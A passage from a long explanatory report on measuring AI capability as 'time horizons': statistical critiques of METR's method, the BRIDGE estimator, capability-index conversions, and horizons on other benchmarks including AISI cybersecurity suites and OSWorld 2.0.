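More flexible models almost always fit the data they were built on better, so Nguyen and Fithian tested all three models on tasks left out of the fitting. They split the 79 task families into five groups of about equal size, fitted each model to four groups and predicted the systems' results in the fifth, repeating this so that each group was the test group once. Splitting by family matters because a model fitted to one crossword would have an unfair advantage in predicting results on another.

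They scored the predictions in four ways. The penalties below are for a prediction of 60% on a single run.

| Score | Penalty if the system succeeds | Penalty if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Threshold score at 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Threshold score at 80% | 0.2 | 0 |

The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, and the Brier score is the squared difference between the prediction and the result. Both measure the accuracy of the whole success curve, while the threshold scores measure only that of the horizon. At 80%, the penalty is 0.8 for a failure on a task shorter than the estimated 80% horizon and 0.2 for a success on a longer task. If the true chance of success on a task is p, the average penalty is 0.8 × (1 − p) when the task is inside the horizon and 0.2 × p when it is outside.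 These are equal when p is 80%, so a forecaster minimizes the average penalty by putting the horizon where the true chance of success is 80%. Results at a single threshold are noisy, so Nguyen and Fithian averaged the scores over thresholds up to five percentage points on either side.

They then calculated each of the four scores with three sets of weights, which counted every task equally, counted every family equally, or used METR's compromise between the two. Models 1 and 2 both had better average scores than the baseline on all 12 resulting measures.

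These 12 wins are weaker evidence than 12 independent ones would be, because the measures all use the same runs and largely rise and fall together. The paper also plots the threshold score at every success rate. A model that does better at every rate is better on any reasonable score. The baseline did worse at almost every success rate above 40%, but less consistently at lower rates.

Most of the gain comes from six systems from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Their new 50% horizons differ substantially from the old ones, and some fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The three success curves are nearly the same for the strongest systems, and for the weakest systems they differ mainly on tasks that those systems almost always fail. The bend in the conversion function therefore has little effect on the horizons of several hours that METR reports for recent systems.

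The evidence from any one system is weak. When Nguyen and Fithian compared Model 2 with the baseline separately for each of the 26 systems, most of the 95% intervals for the difference included zero. The evidence for the curved models comes from pooling the systems, where small differences in the same direction add up. Even then, the unit of evidence is the family, and there are only 79 families.

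### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

The conversion function is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time and close to a straight line elsewhere. An AI system that can do about half of the three-minute tasks can do almost half of the half-hour tasks. The function bends in the same place in Models 1 and 2, so this finding does not depend on the family effects, the residuals or the correlated runs.

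In an invented example of this function, a one-second task has difficulty 0 and each doubling of human time adds 0.5 in log-odds, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it adds only 0.1. The table shows the horizons of six systems. Those in the last column are calculated from the straight line that best fits the bent function over a suite of tasks spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 18 hours.

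| Ability of the system | 50% horizon from the bent function | 50% horizon from the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 2.45 | 30 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 3.51 | 3 minutes | 6.4 minutes |
| 3.69 | 10 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 3.84 | 30 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 4.84 | 2 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 5.51 | 5 hours | 5 hours |

Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon takes a gain in ability of 0.33. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which is also a tenfold increase, takes 1.66, five times as much. The first gain raises a system's success rate on tasks at its old horizon from 50% to 58%, and the second raises it from 50% to 84%. Nguyen and Fithian also conclude from the real data that the jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

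Equal multiples of human time are therefore not equal steps in ability, at least in this range. METR's chart makes them look equal because its logarithmic axis gives every doubling the same height. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* calls for a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. If Nguyen and Fithian are right, human time does not meet this standard, even if we accept log-odds as the measure of ability.

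Even if log-odds are an arbitrary choice of scale, another sensible scale would not make the steps equal. Nguyen and Fithian plot each system's chance of success against its release date at seven fixed human times, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. At all seven, the chances differ much less between a system with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon than between other neighbouring systems. Two systems with nearly the same success rates on tasks of every length are nearly equal on any sensible scale.

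The flat stretch also makes horizons there hard to estimate precisely. In the invented example, an error of 0.1 in a system's estimated ability shifts its horizon by a factor of two if the horizon is between 2 and 30 minutes, but by only 15% elsewhere. The difference between a 5-minute and a 10-minute horizon may then be mostly noise, even when the ability estimates are fairly good.

Two earlier analyses found a straight line adequate for relating difficulty to human time. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss plotted tasks' estimated difficulty against their human time and saw little curvature, although the tasks scattered widely and some of the shortest were much easier than expected. *BRIDGE* (2026), a method for inferring human time from AI results, reports that a straight line accounts for 81% of the variation in difficulty on METR's tasks. Neither result is strong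 evidence against a flat stretch. The invented example was built with one, yet a straight line accounts for 97% of the variation in its typical difficulties, because a local bend barely lowers the overall fit when task lengths range so widely.

Nguyen and Fithian do not determine why the stretch is flat. One possible cause is the time baseliners spend on instructions and forgotten commands, which is weak evidence of how hard a task is for AI. The stretch also begins close to the point where METR's suite changes from quick questions to HCAST's computer tasks, so the flatness could be specific to this suite. A suite with better coverage between one minute and one hour might show a different shape.

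### Abilities that look like horizons

Model 2 estimates an ability α for each system as well as a horizon. Nguyen and Fithian call the α values Rasch abilities because the shared slope makes the model related to Rasch's. They converted the abilities into minutes with the formula 2^(u + v × α) instead of the conversion function, choosing the constants u and v to match METR's published horizons as closely as possible. The match was almost exact, with an R² of 0.996.

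The two constants can only shift and stretch the ability scale, so they cannot make series of different shapes match. If the published horizons are spread evenly over eight doublings, from about 3 minutes to 13 hours, an R² of 0.996 leaves a typical discrepancy of about 11%, far less than the uncertainty in the horizons themselves. Any two sensible measures of the same results would agree fairly well, but Model 2's own horizons, which do use the bent conversion function, are visibly further from METR's figures. Nearly all of that disagreement is between 2 and 30 minutes.

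The table of invented systems shows how this can happen. The last column is a fixed exponential function of the first, as it always is under METR's formula, because a straight conversion line turns equal steps in ability into equal multiples of time. Each system's ability depends on its results across the whole suite, and the flat stretch is a small part of that suite, so fitting a straight line barely changes the ability estimates and distorts only their conversion into minutes. The invented system with a true 50% horizon of 30 minutes would appear on METR's chart at 12 minutes.

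METR's curve thus seems to measure general ability on its tasks and convert it to minutes at a constant rate. Nguyen and Fithian argue that if the conversion function really is flat in places, these figures should not be called time horizons, though they remain useful as measures of ability.

Equal multiples of a true horizon are unequal steps in ability, but equal multiples of METR's published figures are close to equal steps on the Rasch scale, so the complaint about unequal steps largely does not apply to them. In the middle of the range, however, the published figures are no longer the human time at which a system succeeds half the time. If the conversion function is bent, no single number can have both properties, and an analyst has to choose between even steps and units that can be read as human time. Plotting the abilities themselves would be a more honest way to compare systems, but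 few readers would understand the units.

The agreement also may not last, because it depends on the function being close to straight over most of the suite. If the function had a larger bend, or several, a straight-line fit would distort the abilities too, and METR's figures would measure neither thing well.

### Three steps and five questions

The bent function is one result of capability anchoring, which involves estimating difficulties and abilities, fitting a curve that converts the anchor into difficulty, and inverting that curve. Nguyen and Fithian carried out these steps separately, using a Rasch model and then a monotone spline, and found that this did nearly as well as Models 1 and 2. The baseline and Model 1 perform the first two steps at once. Model 2 alternates between them, using the current curve to improve the difficulty and ability estimates and then refitting the curve to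 those estimates, until the numbers converge.

Carrying out the steps does not guarantee that the result means anything. Nguyen and Fithian set out five questions that an analyst should be able to answer favourably:

1. Do the tasks represent real work, so that solving them shows capability in the sense people care about?
2. Do one number per task and one per system describe the results well, or would a richer model fit much better?
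3. Does the anchor have an objective meaning that is the same for every task and worth measuring, and have researchers measured it accurately or allowed for the errors?
4. Does the anchor predict how hard tasks are for AI?
5. Does the relationship between the anchor and difficulty stay the same along the scale, so that equal differences can be read equally, and if not, can the analyst allow for the change?

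They assume a favourable answer to the first three and test only the last two, which they call predictiveness and comparability.

Predictiveness would fail if one system had a much longer horizon than another but was only slightly more likely to succeed on tasks at either horizon. To check for this, Nguyen and Fithian plot each task's estimated difficulty against its human time, both in standard deviations, and compare the fitted curve with a line of slope 0.71. On that line, human time explains half of the variance in difficulty (0.71² is about 0.5). A curve at least that steep indicates that human time is a useful anchor. METR's tasks meet this threshold over the range as a whole but not between 2 and 30 minutes. Where the curve is flat and the points are widely scattered, difficulty may be unpredictable, or some covariate other than human time may predict it. The plot does not show which.

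A tenfold increase in human time corresponds to the same change in difficulty at every point on the curve only if the slope is constant. If the slope were gentle but constant, human time would be a weak predictor, but tenfold increases would still be comparable. In the flat stretch, human time predicts little, and a tenfold increase isn't comparable to one on either side because the slope is different.

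The assumed answers can affect the tested ones. If the recorded human times are wrong by a factor that changes with task length, the conversion function will bend even if the true relationship is straight. The flat stretch could then partly reflect how METR times short tasks, which belongs to the third question. This kind of error could also arise if stronger baseliners took the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

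The paper's data also bear on the second question. If a system's runs on a task agree because the task suits that system in particular, a single difficulty per task is not enough, since the same task is easy for one system and hard for another of equal ability. Adding a correlation between runs stops such cases from distorting the fit, but it does not explain which tasks suit which systems. Barry considers the choice of tasks and the weakness of human time as a stand-in for difficulty to be the two largest uncertainties in METR's results. The first uncertainty concerns whether the tasks are representative, which Nguyen and Fithian leave open, and the other concerns predictiveness.

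Comparability will come into question again with longer tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that checks built on a straight-line model would not reveal further flat or steep stretches. Their curve ends at about 30 hours because their paper appeared six weeks before Kinniment and colleagues reported results on METR's longer tasks. Extending it would take results from many systems of different abilities on tasks with trustworthy human times, and METR has very few such tasks longer than a working day.

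## BRIDGE: estimating human time from AI results

METR's scale needs a human time for every task, but times for long tasks are expensive to measure and are often guesses. *BRIDGE*, a method that Fengyuan Liu, Jay Gala and colleagues proposed in February 2026, estimates human times from AI results. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues call their approach an inversion of item response theory because it uses human time as a stand-in for difficulty to predict AI success. Liu and colleagues instead estimate difficulty from AI successes and failures, work out how it relates to human time on METR's timed tasks, and use that relationship to estimate human times for tasks without a measured one.

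### From successes and failures to minutes

The method starts with a table that shows which AI systems completed which tasks in five benchmarks. Only 51% of the cells contain a result. More than 100 of the systems are programming agents from the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard.

| Benchmark | Tasks used | Human times available | Systems also tested on METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's original suite | 170, mostly software | One for each task | 14 |
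| SWE-bench Verified | 500 problems reported in real software projects | Estimates in four bands | 6 |
| Cybench | Security puzzles that at least one system solved | The fastest solver's time | 1 |
| MLE-bench | 38 data-science competitions, each scored in three ways | None used | 0 |
| GDPval | Professional work from 44 occupations | None used | 0 |

METR ran several attempts per task, and Liu and colleagues count a task as solved if at least half of them succeeded. With eight independent attempts, a system that has a 70% chance of success on each would be counted as solving the task 94% of the time. The rule therefore makes METR's tasks appear to separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply than they do.

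Liu and colleagues then fit the two-parameter model to the table to estimate each task's difficulty. Using METR's 170 timed tasks, they fit a straight line:

log(human time) = slope × difficulty + intercept

The line accounts for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time, and each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the time by 2.26. The line is then used to estimate a human time for every task in the other four benchmarks. A system has an even chance of success on a task whose difficulty equals its ability, so its 50% horizon is the human time on the line at that difficulty.

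The paper also gives a theoretical argument for the straight line. If AI capability grows exponentially, ability on the log-odds scale rises steadily with time. METR found that the logarithm of the horizon also rises steadily with time, so the two should be proportional, and difficulty is measured on the same scale as ability. But METR obtained its trend from a success curve that already assumes a straight line, so this argument is not independent evidence for it. The fit to the 170 tasks is better evidence.

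### One prediction with its error

If the line gives a human time of 30 minutes at one difficulty, the inferred time for a SWE-bench task two units harder is 30 × 2.26 × 2.26, or 153 minutes.

If METR's human times are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a factor of 10,000, the R² of 0.81 implies that the line's typical error is a factor of about 3.2.

| | Human time of the task |
|---|---|
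| Best estimate | 2 hours 33 minutes |
| Range for two such tasks in three | 48 minutes to 8 hours |
| Range for 19 such tasks in 20 | 16 minutes to 25 hours |

An error in the logarithm multiplies or divides the time, so the widest range extends 22 hours above the estimate but only a little over two hours below it. Errors of this size mostly cancel out across 500 tasks, unless they shift the whole benchmark in the same direction.

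### Checks against other human times

Liu and colleagues checked the inferred times on two benchmarks whose human times they had not used in the fit. On SWE-bench Verified, annotators had sorted the tasks into four bands, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. The median inferred time rises with each band, and BRIDGE matched the bands much better than the alternatives did. One alternative, based on the share of systems that solved a task, gave times that were too short, probably because it doesn't account for newer benchmarks being tested on stronger systems. The others asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate the time from the task description, and their estimates varied too little between short and long tasks.

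However, agreement with the SWE-bench bands is a mixed result, because METR's own timings of a few SWE-bench tasks suggested that the estimates for the shortest band are much too low. Most of the inferred times for SWE-bench are between 1 minute and 1 hour, with a peak at roughly 4 to 15 minutes. If METR's small sample is representative, many of these times are too short by the standard that the method uses for calibration.

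On Cybench, 92.3% of the inferred times were between half and twice the first solver's recorded time. This looks too good, because a typical error of a factor of 3.2 would put only about 45% of METR's own tasks that close to the fitted line. The R² on Cybench was also only 0.45. Both Cybench figures can hold if the puzzles took similar amounts of time, or if the few misses were very large. If the times were similar, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, guessing the same time for every puzzle would put about 81% within a factor of two. The test therefore gives little evidence of how well the method separates tasks that take minutes from tasks that take days.

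### The trend, compared with METR's

To estimate a trend, Liu and colleagues take the most able system released in each two-month window and convert its ability into a horizon. The 50% horizon doubles about every six months and is roughly two hours for the best system, Claude Opus 4.5. METR's original suite gives a similar doubling time of 165 days (5.4 months) for systems released since 2023. METR's horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 is much longer, at 4 hours 49 minutes, though its confidence interval extends down to 1 hour 49 minutes.

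The direction of the fit may explain part of this difference. Liu and colleagues predict human time from difficulty, which is right for estimating how long an untimed task takes. Tasks that are unusually hard for AI are often hard for reasons other than length, so the best estimate of their time is closer to the average. A horizon in METR's sense requires the opposite fit, which predicts average difficulty from human time. With an R² of 0.81, a line fitted that way and then inverted is steeper by a factor of 1/0.81. Each unit of difficulty would multiply human time by 2.7 instead of 2.26, and the doubling time would fall from 6 months to about 4.9. If the geometric mean time for METR's tasks is between 5 and 10 minutes, the two-hour horizon would become 3.6 to 4.2 hours.

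The agreement on the growth rate is also not fully independent of METR. The 14 systems in METR's part of the table, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all date from before March 2025, so for those years the method largely refits METR's results. Data on later systems come from the other benchmarks, and for Claude Opus 4.5 from SWE-bench alone. None of the systems tested on GDPval or MLE-bench attempted METR's tasks, so those two benchmarks are linked to METR's tasks only indirectly, through SWE-bench and Cybench.

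Liu and colleagues tested the effect of missing results by deleting up to 70% of the results at random. The order of the tasks by difficulty hardly changed, and its rank correlation with the original order was 0.94. But the gaps in the real data are not random, since old systems attempted one set of tasks and new systems mostly attempted others.

### Why inferred times cannot test human time as an anchor

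Suppose a lawyer takes four hours to review a certain kind of contract, but AI systems succeed at it as often as they succeed at half-hour programming tasks. BRIDGE would estimate that the review takes 30 minutes. A system that completes half of these reviews would get a 30-minute horizon, although each one takes a lawyer four hours. Timing lawyers would show that AI is unusually good at this work. BRIDGE's estimates can't show this, because BRIDGE infers shorter times for tasks the tested systems do well and longer times for tasks they do badly.

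BRIDGE may underestimate how long GDPval tasks take people. The most common inferred times are 4 to 15 minutes, which seems short for tasks that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed to reflect their jobs. Lenient grading may contribute, because it makes tasks look easy and BRIDGE then infers short times for them. Gemini 3 Pro graded the results without seeing an expert's version, and a score of 4 out of 5, which the grading instructions describe as "close to meeting the requirements", counted as success.

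For the same reason, BRIDGE gives a system the same 50% horizon on every benchmark, apart from the effects of smoothing and uneven tasks. Liu and colleagues report 1.4 to 2.5 hours for the best systems across four benchmarks. The 80% horizons differ more, from 20 minutes on GDPval to 1.1 hours on MLE-bench, with 54 minutes on METR's tasks, partly because the benchmarks have different slopes. These figures cannot show whether a system can do longer tasks, measured by how long they would take people, in one field than in another.

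Inferred times also make AI systems look more reliable. Tasks with the same inferred time have the same difficulty by construction, which removes the variation in difficulty that shortens METR's 80% horizons. The 80% horizon in BRIDGE is about 40 minutes, a third of the 50% horizon. METR's 80% horizons are typically about a fifth of its 50% horizons, and Claude Opus 4.5's was about one eleventh. METR first put that model's 80% horizon at 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

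If researchers plotted difficulty against inferred time, every point would lie exactly on a line, whether or not human time predicts difficulty. A horizon built on inferred times is an ability score expressed in minutes. To test the anchor, researchers have to time people on at least some of the new tasks, though a small sample may be enough. With a typical error of a factor of 3.2 and 30 unrelated tasks, the average error would usually be within a factor of 1.5, so a larger gap would suggest that the whole benchmark is easier or harder for AI than human completion times imply.

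### The straight line and the flat stretch

BRIDGE's good overall fit does not rule out the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, where difficulty for AI barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. If tasks of 3, 10 and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI, we cannot infer from AI results how long each one takes a human.

In the earlier invented example of a bent conversion function, a straight line would assign about 6 minutes to a typical 3-minute task and about 12 minutes to a typical 30-minute one. Tasks that take people 3 to 30 minutes would therefore bunch between 6 and 12 minutes. The inferred times for SWE-bench and GDPval do peak in that region, at 4 to 15 minutes, though those tasks may really take people that long.

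Differences in the data could also contribute. Nguyen and Fithian had more tasks, and nearly twice as many systems as the 14 used to fit BRIDGE's line, and their difficulty estimates use human time as well as AI results. Fitting a flexible curve to BRIDGE's difficulties, which do not use human time, would show whether the flat stretch is still there. If it is, the estimate for a task in that range should be "somewhere between 2 and 30 minutes".

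### Turning a capability index into a time horizon

A quicker method skips the individual tasks and converts a system's overall capability score into a horizon. Ho and colleagues did this with the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They took the systems that also had a METR horizon, fitted a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of them, and kept the rest for validation. The result, with an R² of 0.85, was

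horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

where C is the capability score. Applying the formula to five of their scores gives:

| AI system | Capability score | Horizon from the formula | METR's horizon (original suite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 3.8 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 56 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 minutes | 86 minutes |
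| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 94 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 138 minutes |

The formula underestimates the horizons of both Claude systems and overestimates those of o3 and GPT-5. A likely reason is that METR's tasks are mostly software, while the index averages over many kinds of test. The formula assumes that each new system has the same mix of strengths as the systems used to fit it.

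Single benchmarks were usually worse predictors. The median R² was 0.62 over the 18 benchmarks with enough data. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning it predicted worse than guessing the average horizon for every system. This is a concern for BRIDGE, which gets most of its results from SWE-bench, although BRIDGE uses individual tasks rather than the overall score.

When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that a gain of 5 points, on the current scale, corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which would mean 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months (about 130 days). That is close to METR's estimate of 131 days for systems since 2023 and slower than its estimate of 89 days for systems since 2024.

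Epoch AI warns that other quantities need not be linear in an index just because the index itself is linear. If the conversion from index to horizon were linear, any change in the index's growth rate would appear in the horizon on the same date and with the same size. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration of the index in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration of METR's horizon in October 2024. The mismatch may be noise, since few systems determine either date, but it does not support a fixed conversion between the two.

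Forecasters use such conversions for systems that METR has not tested or cannot measure. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index with additional internal benchmarks and publishes a chart of the results. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant who has worked with METR and Epoch AI read the scores off the chart and fitted them to METR's horizons. The fit had an R² above 0.99 for the 50% horizon, and predicted horizons of 40.3 hours at 50% and 5.5 hours at 80% for Claude Mythos Preview.

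Anthropic later recalculated the scores with 11 evaluations instead of 25. The consultant repeated the fit in *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, and the predictions for the same system fell to 33.8 hours at 50% and 4.6 hours at 80%. METR had measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, but for an earlier version of Mythos Preview. The consultant cites UK government tests that found a substantial gap between the two versions on cybersecurity tasks, so the 80% prediction is still untested. The 50% prediction was longer than any task METR had at the time, and a close fit to older systems is weak evidence that the same line holds at such lengths.

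The converted hours also depend on METR's definition of human time. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, an essay from November 2026, compares index-based 80% horizons with the lengths of tasks that AI systems complete inside two AI companies. It finds the index-based figures 33 times too long for OpenAI, after the author's adjustment to OpenAI's data, and 41 times too long for Google. The essay attributes part of the gap to METR timing skilled outsiders, while experts on a project may work up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would still leave the figures three or four times too long. The conversion could not have revealed this remaining gap because it relies only on METR's tasks to relate AI results to human time.

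## Human time as the scale for benchmarks in other domains

BRIDGE's human times come from AI results, so researchers cannot use them to test whether human time predicts difficulty for AI outside METR's software tasks. Researchers have run such tests with independent human times on nine public benchmarks, a government suite of cybersecurity tasks and long desktop computer workflows. In most of these cases, longer tasks were harder for AI. Questions about videos were an exception, and many short computer tasks were also hard.

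### Nine benchmarks with improvised human times

In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), Kwa and Cheng worked mostly with published scores. They picked nine benchmarks that had public results for many leading AI systems and some way to estimate how long the tasks take people.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Problems from real software projects | Estimates for an engineer who knows the code |
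| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | Kwa's rough times on similar problems: 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard |
| MATH | Contest mathematics | Kwa's own times on 28 questions |
| Mock AIME | Harder contest mathematics | The exam's time limit, divided among its questions |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | The average of two experts' estimates |
| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | Length of human demonstrations |
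| WebArena | Using websites | Recordings of human attempts |
| RLBench | Moving objects with a robot arm | Length of demonstrations |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video |

Most of these times are much rougher than METR's, and they are for people with different levels of familiarity with the work. The SWE-bench Verified times are for an engineer who already knows the codebase, while METR timed people without that kind of background. These differences make time horizons hard to compare between benchmarks, but they have much less effect on how fast horizons grow within one benchmark.

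METR drops failed human attempts, but for OSWorld, MATH and the Mock AIME, Kwa and Cheng divided the human completion time by the human success rate. This gives the total time people would spend if they tried one after another until somebody succeeded. OSWorld's typical task takes a person about 112 seconds and people succeed 72% of the time, so its adjusted human time is about 155 seconds.

The correction matters much more for the Mock AIME, which has 15 questions and a 180-minute limit. Kwa and Cheng assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, giving a range of roughly 5 to 24 minutes. They estimated that a strong student gets the first question right 98% of the time and the last one 10% of the time, so the last question has a human time of about four hours. Most of the spread in human time comes from how often people fail, so a close link between human time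 and AI success partly reflects that questions people get wrong are also hard for AI.

### Estimating a horizon from an average score

METR's estimator needs the result of every attempt, but most public benchmarks report only averages. When a benchmark gave scores for single tasks or for groups such as easy, medium and hard, Kwa and Cheng chose the horizon and slope that best fit those scores. A single overall score cannot determine both numbers, so when a benchmark reported only that, they assumed METR's average slope, at which each doubling of human time divides the odds of success by 1.8, and found the horizon that would produce the observed score. On METR's own suite, this shortcut's estimates were usually within 25% of the original method's and always within a factor of two.

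The shortcut fails when the true slope is different. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes people 20 minutes:

| Overall score | Horizon if each doubling cuts the odds 1.8-fold | Horizon if each doubling cuts the odds fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 32 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 90% | 4.2 hours | 1 hour |

When the score rises from 60% to 90%, the horizon grows eightfold in the middle column but only about two and a half times in the last one. LiveCodeBench resembles the last column. By Kwa's times, its hard problems take five times as long as its easy ones, but Kwa and Cheng calculate that they would have to take about 40 times as long to match METR's slope. Because success drops by the same amount over only a fivefold increase in time, each doubling of time cuts the odds of success about fourfold. Applying the shortcut to LiveCodeBench therefore greatly exaggerated the horizon of o4-mini,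 an OpenAI system with a high overall score.

Kwa and Cheng also allowed for guessing, so their curve for multiple-choice questions falls towards the chance score instead of zero. With four options, a system that scores 60% gets credit for only about 47%, because the rest could be luck.

### Similar growth at very different lengths

As of March 2025, the best systems had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, contest mathematics and programming, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. On METR's suite, the horizon was about 100 minutes and was doubling about every four months, in the middle of this group.

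Horizons for using computers and websites were 40 to 100 times shorter, but they were growing at a similar rate. Kwa and Cheng put these skills about two years behind the others, which is consistent with a 50-fold gap: 5.6 doublings, or 23 months at four months per doubling.

Tesla's driver-assistance software, which was included among the benchmarks, improved much more slowly. An hour of driving without the driver taking over counted as success on an hour-long task, assuming average speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. If the driver has to take over once every 100 minutes on average, and the risk is constant, the software has a 50% chance of driving for 69 minutes without a takeover. This 50% time horizon doubled about every 20 months, compared with about three months for the Mock AIME. Both doubling times are uncertain, and the driving data come from owners who may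 use the software only where they expect it to work. Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla but does not publish the necessary data.

No domain showed growth that was clearly slower than exponential, but this is weaker evidence than nine benchmarks might suggest, because people tend to build benchmarks for skills in which they expect progress soon. Developers can also readily train on tasks similar to those in benchmarks, because such tasks are easy to run and score. Many of the horizons are longer than the longest task in the benchmark, and the nine benchmarks leave out most of what managers and nurses do.

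The scores are now old. According to the reporting that Faisal cites, the best time horizon on METR's tasks has grown from about an hour in early 2025 to about a working week. When it was still roughly an hour, the essay *Where's my ten minute AGI?* gave the top OSWorld score as a little over 40%, compared with about 73% for people. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) reports that leading systems scored between 79% and 83% by June 2026. AI systems have kept improving quickly at computer use, as the 2025 trend implied, and the original OSWorld is now too easy to measure the best ones.

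### Longer videos are barely harder

Kwa and Cheng excluded a benchmark when, for most systems, doubling the human time cut the odds of success by less than a factor of 1.28. When the effect is smaller than that, they consider human time too weak a predictor for a horizon to be meaningful. Video-MME failed this test. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If we take one minute and 45 minutes as typical lengths, each doubling cut the odds by a factor of only about 1.15. Extending this trend suggests that the system would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes (almost 17 hours).

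A 17-hour horizon would be misleading because video length is a poor estimate of human time, since people can often answer a question by skipping through the video. Kwa and Cheng therefore tried CG-Bench, a benchmark that records how much of each video is relevant to the question. They ran OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on the benchmark's 3,000 questions, and the model's success rate fell by less than one percentage point for each doubling of the relevant footage, a change indistinguishable from zero. They found no benchmark that had timed people on video questions, so measured human times might still predict difficulty better.

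The price of a task was no better as a measure of difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs with known fees, the success of OpenAI's o1 did not correlate significantly with the fee, even though the jobs resemble the software tasks on which human time works well.

Human time can also stop predicting success as systems improve. On GPQA Diamond, questions that take people longer were harder for the older GPT-4 Turbo but only slightly harder for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got most of them right. Kwa and Cheng suggest that errors in the answer key may be one reason. If a system fails only on questions whose official answer is wrong, its failures come from those errors and not from how long the questions take people.

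### Cybersecurity tasks at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI systems, also uses human completion time to measure the difficulty of cybersecurity tasks. Its suite has 96 tasks, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In each one, an AI system has to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained test system. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The longest task takes about 12 hours.

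That analysis, from May 2026, uses 80% horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's, for example, was 16 minutes. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that language models read and write. The limit keeps old and new systems comparable, but it understates what they can do. It probably also makes progress look slower, because recent systems gain the most from higher limits.

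AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The November estimate was the same at the 50% and 80% success levels, so the choice of success rate does not explain the change. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also gives eight months, as an upper bound, and says that 50% horizons rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. The February estimate covers the period since late 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Leaving out any one system gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

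Part of the drop from 8 to 4.7 months may come from the later starting point, as with METR's doubling times. But two systems AISI later tested, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were isolated jumps or the start of a faster trend. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizons over a similar period. The agreement is encouraging, but both trends are based on many of the same systems, and METR's suite also contains cybersecurity tasks.

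AISI's suite soon became too easy. Only six of its tasks take people eight hours or more, and AISI has few measured human times for those. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt with the limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. Without the limit, AISI cannot calculate horizons for the newest systems.

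AISI also sorts the tasks in this suite by the expertise they require instead of the time they take. The levels range from people with a technical background but little cybersecurity knowledge to experts with more than ten years in the field. Success on apprentice-level tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% by late 2025, and in 2025 AISI tested the first system that could complete an expert-level task. These levels measure the expertise that METR tries to leave out of its scale. They also show that AI is improving, but they can't give a doubling time because nobody knows how much harder expert-level tasks are than apprentice-level ones.

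In late 2026 AISI turned to a harder test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both systems completed it in every finished run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did, and describes a rapid advance since April. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI sees no evidence that this acceleration will slow down. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, which is the AI system's working time, not human time. One large test can show that one system is stronger than another, but measuring the difference in doublings requires many tasks of different lengths.

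### Long and short tasks in OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab and its collaborators built OSWorld 2.0 because the tasks in the original OSWorld had become too short and narrow. The new benchmark has 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim with receipts scattered across email, a bank account and an old report. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as in the original. The best system, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks.

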